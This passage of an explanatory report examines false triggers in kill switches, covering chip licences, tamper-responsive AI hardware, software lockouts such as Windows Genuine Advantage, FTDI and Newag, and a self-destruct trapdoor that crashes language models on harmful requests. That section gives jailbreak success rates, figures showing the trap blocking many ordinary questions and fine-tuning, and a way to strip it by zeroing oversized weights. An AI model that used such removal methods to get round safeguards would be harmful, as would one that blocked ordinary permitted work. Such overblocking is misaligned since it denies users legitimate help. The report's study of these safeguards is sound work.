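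Two freight trains collided in New South Wales in 1997 after a missed trigger of this kind. The crew passed signals at danger but kept acknowledging their vigilance device until they could no longer avoid the crash, according to Haworth, Regan and Larsson. Some operators have since made the timing of the device's prompts unpredictable. One Australian operator told the country's transport safety bureau that it had changed a class of locomotives to random intervals of up to 65 seconds after two incidents, because drivers can learn to answer a regular prompt from muscle memory (ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*).

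Other researchers have tried to detect drowsiness more directly. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, tested a camera system on nine train drivers in a simulator. The drivers moved around more as they tired, so the camera tended to lose track of their faces when it was most needed. Poor eye tracking may also have caused false reports of inattention. Five drivers also wore eye-tracking glasses, which lost track of one driver's pupils for five minutes.

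Combining two detectors could prevent many such errors. Aboukhalil (2006), in *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, simulated a train with an eyelid monitor and a device that checks whether the driver is using the controls. Requiring both to agree cut false alarms about tenfold and raised the share of missed alarms by only a few percent. Requiring both above 25 miles per hour but only one at lower speeds worked even better.

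SIFA's low rate of forced stops is probably due largely to its warnings, which give an alert driver five seconds to respond. A chip's owner could have much longer. With a weekly licence, the chip could send a warning when half its allowance was left, more than three days before it locked.

SIFA's main weakness would carry over to chip licences as well. The railway had treated a pedal movement as evidence of alertness, but it showed only that someone could move the pedal. A regulator that renews licences automatically would make a similar mistake if it treated each request as evidence that an honest owner still had the chip.

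### The dispute over requiring chip controls

Supporters argue that on-chip controls could make export rules stronger and narrower. CNAS points out that smugglers already evade the existing rules, and that broader rules would hurt American chipmakers and alienate partner countries. If a seller could prevent unauthorised use after a sale, governments might allow more sales. CNAS says that many chips already have much of the necessary technology, and that operating licences don't require secret monitoring or back doors. It also argues for starting early, since governments could install the controls now and leave them unused until needed. Leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions, and Ansari cites an estimate of another four years before enough chips had them.

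Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes the idea. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, says that Nvidia chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". PC Gamer names the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., as the author. Nvidia was responding to pressure from both the US and China. A US lawmaker had proposed mandatory location checks and limits on whether a chip could start up, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* recounts, and Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspicions that its H20 chips already contained tracking features.

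Nvidia called backdoors and kill switches in chips a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. It compared them to the Clipper chip, a failed 1990s US government project to build government access into telephone encryption. Nvidia also rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can lock or wipe remotely. As PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises the argument, owners can turn that software off and manufacturers can fix it, but neither is possible with a control built into hardware.

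How well these objections apply depends on the design. The objection about fixing flaws is strong against Petrie's blocks, because nobody can correct a mistake in a circuit after the chip is made. It is weaker against CNAS's proposal, which relies partly on firmware that the manufacturer can update. The objection to disabling chips without the owner's knowledge or consent applies poorly to both proposals, since owners would know about the licences and, in Petrie's design, would probably pass them on themselves.

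Nvidia also lists uses that a kill switch could endanger, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar. CNAS wants the controls mainly on specialised data-centre chips, which would exclude much of this equipment. But hospitals and airports can also depend on software that runs in data centres, so a false lockout in a data centre could do far more harm than the rental prices in the table reflect.

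Another objection is that a foreign government could disable a country's chips. Ansari expects many countries to reject such a system. Several governments could share the decision instead, with licences that need approval from all of them or from a majority. Requiring unanimous approval makes false lockouts much more likely. Suppose five governments take part and each is independently unable to respond 1% of the time. If all five must sign, the system can't issue licences for a total of about 18 days a year. If any three are enough, that falls to about five minutes a year, and no single government can lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

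The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on the subject, would help to find illegally diverted chips but wouldn't require a kill switch to stop them from working. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, to show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The options include inspections, statements from companies and signals that reveal a chip's location.

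The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

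At the start of December 2026, Congress was still considering whether to add the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Rehman expected the final text that month. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip measures for the first time.

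A later law could connect location checks to "region locking", which Ansari describes as disabling a chip if nobody can verify where it is. One way to check is to time the chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because each extra 10 milliseconds of delay adds 1,500 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that regulators could assume a chip is in a prohibited country if the measurements don't rule that out. If the result is only an inspection, a congested network inconveniences an honest owner. With region locking, it could shut down the owner's chips.

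## Erasure and self-destruction on signs of tampering

A thief who can't get licences for a stolen chip may try to open it and remove the lock. A tamper response is meant to stop this by erasing the device's secrets or destroying the device before the intruder reaches anything useful. Makers of cryptographic hardware have built tamper responses into their devices for decades, and several groups now want similar protection for AI chips.

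### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module is a small, heavily protected computer that stores secret keys and uses them for other machines, for example to check card PINs. In many designs, a mesh of fine conducting tracks surrounds the circuit board. If a drill or probe breaks a track, a monitoring circuit inside the module erases the keys, which is called zeroization.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the mesh that IBM uses. Its tracks wind through four layers of flexible film under hard, opaque resin, and on the most sensitive layer they are no more than 0.3 mm apart. The layout varies from one module to the next, so an attacker who maps one mesh can't use the map on another. The keys are stored in memory that loses its contents without power, so they can be erased almost instantly. A battery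 keeps the memory and the monitoring circuit running whenever the module is unplugged.

The US government's standard for such modules, FIPS 140, has four levels. From level 3 up, a module should detect physical attacks and erase its keys, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021). A simple sensor can be enough for level 3. One level 3 Amazon module has a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal switch that erases the keys. A technician who removed the cover for a legitimate reason would presumably erase them too.

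Level 4 requires an envelope that detects intrusion from any direction, as well as protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) found only four products on sale with this rating.

HP had versions of one module certified at levels 3 and 4. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version also erased its keys when the temperature left a set range. The higher-rated version could therefore lose its keys in one more way without being attacked.

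### Cold, shipping and flat batteries

The monitoring circuit has to be running before the module leaves the factory, or someone could tamper with the module on the way to the customer. But a parcel may get colder, hotter and more shaken than a machine in a server room. Immler and colleagues say that these conditions make false alarms more likely, and that suppliers therefore usually send the modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

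One HP module registers temperatures below −20 °C or above 100 °C as tampering, according to Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*. A module left overnight in a parked van during a northern winter could reach the lower limit.

These modules also lose their keys when their batteries run out, so they can't stay in storage indefinitely. HP's module had ten batteries, two on one circuit board and eight on another. Designers can't ignore a loss of power, because an attacker could disable the sensors while the power is off. Staat and colleagues say a system like theirs must treat even a brief loss of power as tampering.

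It is hard for outsiders to establish how often modules erase their keys by mistake. Manufacturers tend to keep the details of their tamper sensors secret, and a customer whose module fails has little reason to announce it. The insulated boxes suggest only that suppliers take the risk seriously.

Zeroization triggered by a false alarm leaves the hardware intact. If the owner has a backup of the keys, the loss may be limited to downtime and the work of checking that nobody broke in.

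### Telling heat from a drill

Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery. Its mesh is a physical unclonable function, meaning that tiny manufacturing variations make each cover unique. When the device starts, it measures the electrical capacitance between the mesh's tracks and calculates its key from the measurements. A hole in the cover changes them, so the device calculates the wrong key and can't decrypt its data. While the device is off, it has no running alarm that could misfire and no stored key that a flat battery could erase.

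But the measurements also change with temperature. Garb and colleagues found that warming a cover from 20 °C to 60 °C changed most of its 128 readings by up to 700 points, and some by as much as 1,500. A hole 0.3 mm wide changes at least 23 of the readings by 500 points or more, so no single limit on the size of a change can distinguish a hole from warming.

Their solution is an error-correcting code, a calculation that recovers the right key from slightly wrong measurements. They chose one that can repair the errors caused by normal variation but not those caused by drilling. In simulations, an attacker who had drilled through the cover would still have had to try about 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys.

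An attacker who drills through the cover may not gain much by repairing the hole. Immler and colleagues drilled a 5 mm hole and rejoined the cut tracks with thin copper wire. They made this easier by doing some of the repairs before mounting the cover, but eighteen readings were still wrong, too many for their error correction to fix.

Designers of these covers aim to recover the correct key with a probability above 1 − 10⁻⁶ or even 1 − 10⁻⁹, according to Maringer and Hiller's *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025). These are targets, not results from the field. If 100,000 devices each started once a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would mean about one failed start every ten days, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ about one every 27 years.

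Such a failure is also milder than an erasure. If heat or electrical noise caused it, the device can try again after cooling down, because the intact cover still determines the same key. The device can't try again if it is also designed to destroy itself after a failed check.

### Sensing with radio waves

A mesh is difficult to wrap around a whole server. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. A needle pushed into the case changes these measurements, but so do fans and heat. The researchers warn that too sensitive a threshold leads to needless shutdowns or "completely bricked devices".

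To gauge the problem, the researchers ran a server for ten days, switching its processors between idle and full load about every three hours while a robot inserted needles 1 mm thick. The readings rose and fell with the load. They then used 300 readings from the untouched server to find the 30% of radio frequencies that varied most, and ignored those. This made readings with a needle inserted much easier to distinguish from normal ones, although the two still overlapped slightly at times.

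Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, used needles 0.3 mm thick to test a radio tamper sensor on a desktop computer. They set the alarm threshold at the largest deviation measured without a needle, so none of those measurements counted as a false alarm. The sensor detected the needle at all 250 positions when it used a very wide band of radio frequencies, but missed 77.2% of them with one narrow band, which would interfere less with other radio equipment.

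The sensor could still raise false alarms in use, even though it raised none in this test. If conditions stay the same and the readings are independent, a new reading has about a 1 in 250 chance of exceeding the largest of 250 earlier ones. With that largest reading as its threshold, a sensor that took a reading every 2.5 seconds would raise a false alarm about every ten minutes. A commercial product would have to use a higher threshold or wait for several suspicious readings in a row. Either change would give an attacker more opportunity to tamper undetected.

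### The flexHEG proposal

AI chips create a new need for tamper protection because a model's weights must be unencrypted while the chip computes with them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protection against the most capable attackers, therefore calls for comprehensive tamper protection on the chips that handle the weights. It leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment and says the response to tampering may include zeroization.

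A more ambitious proposal, flexHEG (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would seal a second processor in with the AI chip. This processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used or enforce rules on its use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which tampering would erase all secrets on both processors, including the key that signs the proofs. Permanently disabling the AI chip would be optional.

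After a false trigger of the milder response, the chip could still compute but couldn't prove what it had done. If the rules required such proof, the chip would be out of use until someone inspected it and installed a new key.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a conductive mesh or radio sensing to detect a break-in, with extra sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage and temperature. They list three ways to disable the chip:

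- Capacitors could send a damaging surge of voltage through it. Manufacturers could add these to existing designs.
- Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, could leave the chip in a state in which it can't work. Its maker would have to design them into the chip.
- A reactive material on its surface could burn out critical parts. They call this option more experimental.

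The sensors and the disabling mechanism would be separate from the second processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. This separation should also mean that mistakes in the processor's software could block the chip but not destroy it. It would not prevent faults in the tamper circuit itself, such as a failure of the charged capacitor beside the expensive chip, which can happen regardless of what the sensors detect.

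Power cuts raise the same problem here as in hardware security modules, but the outcome is costlier. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, lists batteries and a power supply during shipping as possible solutions. A third option is a circuit that needs power to hold back the destructive mechanism, so losing power sets it off. This would defeat an attacker who drained the battery, but an owner who let the battery run down would lose the chip.

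### Heat and repairs

Security modules are small and run cool, whereas a leading AI chip can give off 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne say the enclosure wall can go between the chip and its cooling plate, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well, or around both, in which case air or liquid must carry the heat out. For air cooling, they suggest metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and radio sensors to check the foam's shape. Moving air, vibrating pumps and rapid temperature changes would all make normal operation harder to distinguish from tampering.

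AI hardware also breaks often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Many faults require a technician to open the equipment, which is what tamper sensors are designed to detect.

Larger enclosures would be quicker to develop, but they make the repair problem worse. If each chip had a 5% chance per year of needing a repair, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a 97% chance of needing at least one repair within a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. At about 3.6 failures a year, the rack would need around 18 spares to last five years.

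The alternative is to let technicians switch off the sensors, but an attacker could then pose as a technician or bribe one. If the enclosure holds a single chip, the owner can leave it sealed and replace the whole unit, but this means buying a new one even when a repair might have saved the chip.

Apple's "Error 53" shows how a security check can treat a repair as an attack. The iPhone 6 checked whether its fingerprint sensor was the one Apple had matched to the phone, since a substitute might help a thief get into it. Independent repair shops had fitted some phones with parts that failed the check. These phones kept working until their owners installed a software update, which disabled them. Apple first defended the check as a security measure, but later apologised and released another update that restored the phones.

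An Australian court later fined Apple for telling affected customers that they had lost their right to a remedy because of a third-party repair, not for the security check itself. Apple could correct its mistake because the phones were only locked.

### How rare false triggers would have to be

Petrie and Aarne include "infrequent false positives" among their 25 design goals but give no number for it. They roughly guess that a flexHEG system could add 1% to 2% to costs in typical cases before becoming a significant burden, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support.

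The 1% figure gives an idea of what "infrequent" might mean. If each false trigger destroyed one chip and false triggers used up the whole 1%, one chip in 100 could be lost this way over its life. If the chips lasted five years, Meta's 16,000 would have about five false triggers in 54 days, which would be hardly noticeable among 466 interruptions. The lost training time would matter less than the price of the chips.

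Even this rate would be hard to achieve with many sensors. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat the enclosure at a single point. Ten sensors would trigger falsely ten times as often as one, so losing no more than one chip in 100 over five years would require each sensor to misfire no more than once in 5,000 years. Ten sensors that each misfired once in 20 years, the rate in the industrial example, would destroy the chip after two years on average.

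Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce random misfires, as voting does in industry, but an attacker could then set off one sensor without triggering the safeguard. It would also help little when one cause affects all the sensors. When the fans stopped at Microsoft's European data centre in 2017, servers overheated and switched themselves off. If AI chips had been designed to destroy themselves at high temperatures, a similar accident could destroy every chip in a hall. An average loss of one chip in 100 could therefore mean a few losses every month, or thousands in one afternoon after years with none.

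Because a cooling failure can also trigger them, temperature sensors seem better suited to erasing keys or shutting the chip down than to destroying it. An attacker might learn to exploit the milder response, but the owner would still have the chips after a cooling failure.

### When a broken seal is enough

A tamper-evident enclosure takes no action when someone opens it but, like a seal, shows later inspectors that it has been opened. A tamper-responsive enclosure acts immediately. If someone accidentally damages a seal, the owner faces an inspection and some suspicion.

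Discovering tampering later is enough if the owner fears getting caught and has to tamper with many chips to gain anything. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly alters 1,000 of them to get around a limit on training. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, if the seals always showed the damage. If the company had opened only one chip to copy a secret model, the same inspection would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and the copy would already exist by then.

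| What needs protection | When the safeguard must work | Response | Result of a false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of how chips were used | By the next inspection | A seal shows the damage | An inspection |
| Model weights or secret keys | Before an intruder can read them | The device erases its keys | Downtime and new keys |
| Limits on future use, if the owner may openly break them | Before the owner can remove the limits | The chip disables itself permanently | A new chip |

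Only the case in the last row calls for destruction. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a country that openly abandons a treaty and keeps its chips. It no longer cares what inspectors find, and erasing the keys would not stop it from using the processors. They also consider a lock in which the chip can't run without encrypted firmware and tampering destroys the key. But the country would need only one leaked copy of the firmware to run all its chips.

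Some older seals used in arms control can apparently be defeated, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with cameras and other measures. They also propose that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, with an investigation if it stops. This is a dead-man switch that only raises an alert, so if a broken network cable triggered it, someone would just have to visit the data centre.

Their plan for a first version starts with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they think could be ready for use within one to three years. Starting there seems right, because inspectors would learn how often maintenance, heat and vibration look like tampering before anyone connects the same sensors to something that destroys chips.

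### Models that crash on harmful requests

Developers can also build the trigger into the model. In *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026) altered language models so that harmful requests would make them crash. Their method pushes a calculation past the largest number that the model's number format can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in the format they used. The result becomes "infinity", later calculations turn it into "not a number", and the software can no longer choose the next word.

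They set the trap in three steps:

1. They ran up to 500 harmless and 260 harmful requests through a model and recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers.
2. They looked for patterns that were almost absent from the harmless requests and as strong as possible in the harmful ones.
3. They added huge weights that respond to these patterns in two places within one attention head, a component that relates words to one another. The model multiplies the outputs of these two places together.

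The huge weights have almost nothing to act on when a request is harmless. A harmful request brings each output close to the square root of the largest possible number, and their product exceeds the limit.

This "Self-Destruct" method crashes the program but leaves the weights unchanged, and the operator can restart the program for the next request. In a service that handles many users' requests together, though, one crash might interrupt them all.

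The researchers tested ten models with four sets of attacks and four sets of ordinary questions, using 100 prompts from each. On average, the trap cut the success rate of the attacks from 20% to 6%. It also raised the share of ordinary questions that the models failed to answer from under 1% to 6%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the crashes would be triggered by harmful requests, even if the trap caught every one.

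The false-alarm rate varied widely between models. The trap never misfired on one version of Falcon3, but on one version of Llama 3.2 it blocked 36% of the questions in a test of everyday physical knowledge. During calibration, harmful requests had set off the trap at least 97 percentage points more often than harmless ones in every model, so at most 3% of the harmless ones could have triggered it. As with Gao's alarm thresholds, a low false-alarm rate on one set of cases didn't ensure a low rate on another.

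Some alternatives did worse. When the smallest Llama model judged its own answers for harm, it blocked 87% of the questions in one test.

The trap's effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. Average accuracy fell by as much as 5.5 percentage points in one model but rose by almost 18 in another, which gained 44 points on a single science test. A trap for harmful requests has no obvious way to teach a model science, so the gain more likely reflects a change in how the model presented its answers. This is also a reason to be cautious about the smaller changes.

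### The cost to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. Attackers can use it to remove a model's safeguards, but hospitals, companies and researchers also use it for their own work. Katz and colleagues tried to fine-tune their altered models with different training methods, batch sizes and graphics cards. Every attempt failed at the first step because the huge weights made it impossible to calculate how the model should change.

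The trap is presented as protection against attackers, but training on only harmless examples failed in the same way. As a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning, the trap had a false-trigger rate of 100%.

An attacker who knows about the trap can also remove it. Ordinary weights in these models are below 100, so a search for anything above 100,000 would find the altered weights, and setting them to zero would disable the trap. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this as a significant limitation. Anyone who downloads the model to misuse it has a strong reason to look for the trap, whereas a small company that wants a better customer-service model may conclude that the download is faulty. A published warning would help the company, but also the attacker.

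The trap is harder to remove if users can reach the model only through its developer's servers. But a developer who controls the servers can also run a separate monitor, adjust the monitor's threshold when it blocks too much, and fine-tune the model without first removing a trap.

A better design would let harmless fine-tuning succeed and ruin the model only when the training was harmful. It would have to identify the purpose of the training from the examples alone, but someone might train a model on thousands of abusive messages either to filter such messages or to generate them.

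## Software disabled by licence checks and copy protection

Software companies were disabling their customers' programs long before anyone proposed doing the same to AI chips, mostly to stop people who had not paid. Wrongly locking a program usually does less damage than destroying a chip, but wrongful locks have affected far more people, and the details of what went wrong are public in several cases.

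### The Windows fault of August 2007

Windows Genuine Advantage was Microsoft's system for checking that a copy of Windows was licensed. New copies had to be activated, and later validations checked that they were still genuine. On Friday 24 August 2007, someone at Microsoft accidentally put unfinished code on the live servers. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that the servers had not yet received a related change in how they encrypted and decrypted product keys, so they rejected customers with valid keys.

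Engineers reversed the mistake in less than 30 minutes, which repaired activation. They assumed that this had repaired validation too, and had no monitoring to detect that it hadn't. Microsoft learned of the continuing problem that evening from calls to its helplines and posts on its forum, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Fixes Validation Issue that Withheld Vista Features*. Validation worked properly again at about 11:15 on Saturday morning, nearly 20 hours after the trouble began. In *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007), Microsoft put the number of affected systems at fewer than 12,000.

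On those machines, Windows Vista lost its transparent graphics, optional updates, and a feature that uses a memory stick to speed up the computer. Security updates still arrived, but the built-in anti-malware program removed only threats rated "severe", so paying customers wrongly flagged as pirates were slightly less protected. A message saying that the copy was not genuine stayed on the screen until the computer passed a new check. Softpedia's *Windows Genuine Advantage Turns Genuine Windows Vista into Pirated Copies* described a much harsher penalty, a "Reduced Functionality Mode" that left only the most basic functions. Vista did have such a mode, but by Microsoft's account the August fault disabled much less. Microsoft later replaced the mode with repeated warnings.

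Microsoft had designed the system to give customers the benefit of the doubt, so a computer that could not reach the servers passed the check. This didn't help in August because the servers were still running and were failing the copies they checked. A reader who commented on Microsoft's explanation asked why the engineers hadn't disconnected the servers while they worked on the fault, since every copy would then have passed. Microsoft knew about the problem by Friday evening, and disconnecting the servers then would have protected everyone who had not yet failed a check.

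Licences for AI chips can't use the same default of passing the check when the chip is offline, because a thief could then pass by unplugging the network cable. But a one-week licence renewed halfway through its term would have lasted through a 20-hour fault.

The fault also damaged trust, which is harder to measure than the 12,000 systems affected. A software developer in Germany wrote in another comment that when Vista failed the check, theft of the licence key seemed the only explanation, and the developer blamed a son and a daughter's friend. Both were still angry days later. The developer also spent two hours on the phone and online with support staff who knew nothing about the fault and questioned the key. Microsoft admitted telling some customers that the servers might be down until Tuesday, even though they were already working.

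Microsoft improved its monitoring, escalated problems faster and added checkpoints before anyone could change the live servers. Within three months it had also held more than a dozen drills, according to an article reposted on the blog Technobash. These measures should make wrong results less frequent and shorter-lived, but they did nothing for a customer who received one. In the analyst's report *Windows Genuine Advantage Outage*, Cherry (2007) found "some operational naivete" and criticised the company for refusing to call the failure an outage. Microsoft had a technical reason to refuse, since every copy would have passed the check in a real outage, but the distinction probably mattered little to people locked out of features.

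### Counterfeit chips in other people's products

The chip company FTDI makes a cheap, widely counterfeited converter that connects devices with a serial port, an older type of connection, to a computer's USB socket. In October 2014, people began to find that devices containing counterfeits had stopped working on every computer they tried.

Every USB device reports two numbers, which identify its vendor and product. Windows uses them to choose a driver, the program that operates the device. The counterfeits reported FTDI's numbers, so Windows gave them FTDI's driver. Hackaday's *Watch That Windows Update* (2014) reported that a version of the driver dated 26 August 2014 left genuine chips alone but set a counterfeit's product number to zero, so that Windows, Linux and OS X no longer recognised it. The chip keeps this number when it has no power, so moving the device to another computer did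 not fix it. SparkFun's *FTDI Drivers and Counterfeit Chips* noted that an owner might be able to restore the number, but any Windows computer with the new driver would immediately change it again.

The detector seems to have worked well. It fired on counterfeits and not on genuine chips, so most of these cases were not false triggers in the strict sense. But the harm fell on the device's owner, who usually had no idea what was inside it, rather than on the counterfeiter, who had already been paid. Even the company that designed the device might not have known. Techdirt's *IP Is No Excuse* points out that contract manufacturers sometimes quietly substitute knock-offs for the parts a design specifies, so a developer who had ordered genuine FTDI chips could still have sold products that the driver then disabled.

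The quickest way to stop the driver was through Windows Update, which had delivered it. Within two days of the first wide report, FTDI had withdrawn the driver and Microsoft had rolled back two versions of it, according to Hackaday's *FTDI Screws Up, Backs Down* (2014). Withdrawing the driver didn't restore the numbers it had already erased, so owners still had to repair their disabled devices. FTDI acknowledged that it had worried its genuine customers but said it would keep actively deterring counterfeits. It promised a replacement driver that would not communicate with counterfeits or alter them.

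When a later version of the driver detected a counterfeit chip, it sent the text "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!" in place of the real data (Hackaday's *FTDI Drivers Break Fake Chips* (2016)). This works as a warning for someone reading a screen, but serial connections often link one machine to another. A machine that expects a temperature or a command might ignore the text, stop, or do something its designers never considered. Hackaday warned that the text could break some products, and had been concerned about medical and industrial equipment since the first driver. Refusing to connect would probably have been safer, because designers of such equipment at least expect that a cable will sometimes come loose.

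### Logisticon and Revlon

In 1989 the cosmetics company Revlon hired Logisticon, a small Silicon Valley firm, to write stock-control software for its warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey. Revlon said the software never worked properly. On 9 October 1990 it told Logisticon it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would make no more payments until the firm fixed the faults.

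A week later, in the early hours of 16 October, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers, using the access it needed to develop and test the system, and disabled all of its own software there. Both warehouses stopped for three days, and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home, according to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990). In a fax sent a few hours after the shutdown, Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, wrote that he had been "forced into using the only leverage available" and that the systems could be running again within hours of an agreement on payment. Logisticon restored the software on 19 October, which Gallagher said it did under some pressure.

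Revlon sued, describing the fax as extortion. Logisticon called the shutdown a "repossession", said it had destroyed no data, and accused a giant corporation of using a small company's work without paying. The two firms settled out of court on undisclosed terms, so no judge decided whether Revlon owed the money, which would have made the trigger correct. If the software was as bad as Revlon said, the trigger was false. Logisticon had decided the question itself, although it had an interest in the answer.

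The shutdown put strong pressure on Revlon because it cost far more than the disputed bill. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the bill at $180,000 and reported Revlon's claim that the warehouses had been unable to ship as much as $60 million in goods. Gitter (1993), in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*, gives $20 million in delayed deliveries, still more than 100 times the bill. Much of this was delay rather than loss, and Revlon, which had two other distribution centres, said shops would not run short. Even so, a customer in that position might pay a bill it did not owe to get its warehouses working again.

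### The law on electronic self-help

In law, "self-help" means enforcing one's rights without going to court, as a lender does when it takes back a car. Gitter examined whether the American rules for repossessing goods also allowed what Logisticon had done. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules adopted by US states, a creditor with a security interest in goods could repossess them after a default, or make equipment unusable where it stood, without a "breach of the peace". This condition was the main restraint on repossession, but it exists to prevent violence, so it had little force when a vendor disabled software by telephone and nobody met face to face.

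A customer could argue that it had given the vendor access only to develop and test software, and that using that access to disable the software broke federal computer-crime law. A Minnesota court rejected a similar argument in 1991. Two farm-equipment dealers had stopped paying for leased computers and software, and the court found that their contract authorised the vendor to deactivate the software. Traditional repossession rules also kept debtors from recovering lost earnings, on the theory that they had brought the loss on themselves. Gitter thought this needed rethinking for software, because a small business might withhold payment over a fault without realising that the vendor could shut down the whole business. He argued for allowing self-help only in limited circumstances.

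The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law that states could choose to adopt, set such limits. Virginia enacted a version in 2000. It bans electronic self-help altogether in mass-market transactions. For other software, Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* sets these conditions for a vendor that wants to disable a program after cancelling the licence:

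- The customer must have agreed separately to the clause that allows it. Accepting the licence as a whole is not enough.
- The vendor must notify a person the customer has named, explain the alleged breach, say whom to contact about it, and then wait 45 days.
- The vendor may not go ahead if it has reason to know that the result will be substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that affects outsiders.

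A customer can ask a court to block the shutdown, and the court must consider the request promptly. If the vendor breaks the rules, the customer can recover its direct losses. The customer can also recover consequential losses, such as lost business, even if the licence excludes them, provided the vendor gave no notice, had reason to know that the public might suffer, or was warned by the customer during the waiting period about the likely damage.

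Under these rules, Logisticon could not have disabled Revlon's software before 23 November, even if it had sent notice on the day Revlon stopped paying. When Revlon went to court on 22 October, the judge set a hearing for 15 November. A 45-day wait therefore gives a customer a reasonable chance of reaching a judge before the software stops, and gives a vendor with a weak case a reason to settle.

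Another section of the Code of Virginia covers automatic restraints. A program may have a built-in limit, but the section does not authorise a vendor to use an automatic restraint to enforce its remedies for a breach of contract. To enforce them, the vendor has to act deliberately and follow the self-help procedure. This keeps a person in the decision, which seems sensible because a program can rarely detect whether someone has broken a contract.

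The Virginia rules suit disputes about money, where the customer can later pay for 45 days of unpaid use. That wait would be far too long for a dangerous AI model. However, the ban on harming outsiders and the damages for wrongly disabling software don't depend on the waiting period, and the AI Kill Switch Act contains neither.

### The trains that would not start

In 2021 the Polish regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie needed an overhaul for 11 Impuls trains that the manufacturer Newag had delivered in 2017. An independent workshop, SPS Mieczkowski, won the contract over Newag and one other bidder, and had 60 working days to overhaul each train. By April 2022 the workshop had trains that it couldn't start.

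The trains showed no sign of an error. Koleje Dolnośląskie charged SPS penalties that eventually reached 2 million zloty, about €462,000, and concluded that the workshop did not know how to service modern trains. It sent the trains back to Newag, which charged a fee and found that they worked, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023).

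SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to study the software in the trains' control computers. They reported finding code that locked a train under certain conditions, and their findings became public in December 2023. Woźniak (2024), in *Newag admits*, describes three of these conditions:

- the train had not moved for more than 21 days
- its satellite position was inside an area that covered an independent workshop
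- the date fell within a preset period

The standstill condition would lock almost any train during a long overhaul, whoever carried it out, which may be why other trains also had the location check. The cruder date condition locked one train, 31WE-015, from 21 November until 1 December and again from 21 December until 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service the train in November 2021, but the lock returned on the same dates each year, long after that overhaul.

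Dragon Sector freed most of the locked trains by changing values in the memory that stores settings. They left the program itself alone because railway rules require a changed program to be certified again before the train can carry passengers. The lock on 31WE-015 depended only on the calendar, so they had to leave it in place. The certification rule protects passengers from careless changes, but here it also kept the fault from being removed. An AI system that needed official approval for every software change could keep a bad trigger for the same reason.

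### Newag's denial and the lawsuit

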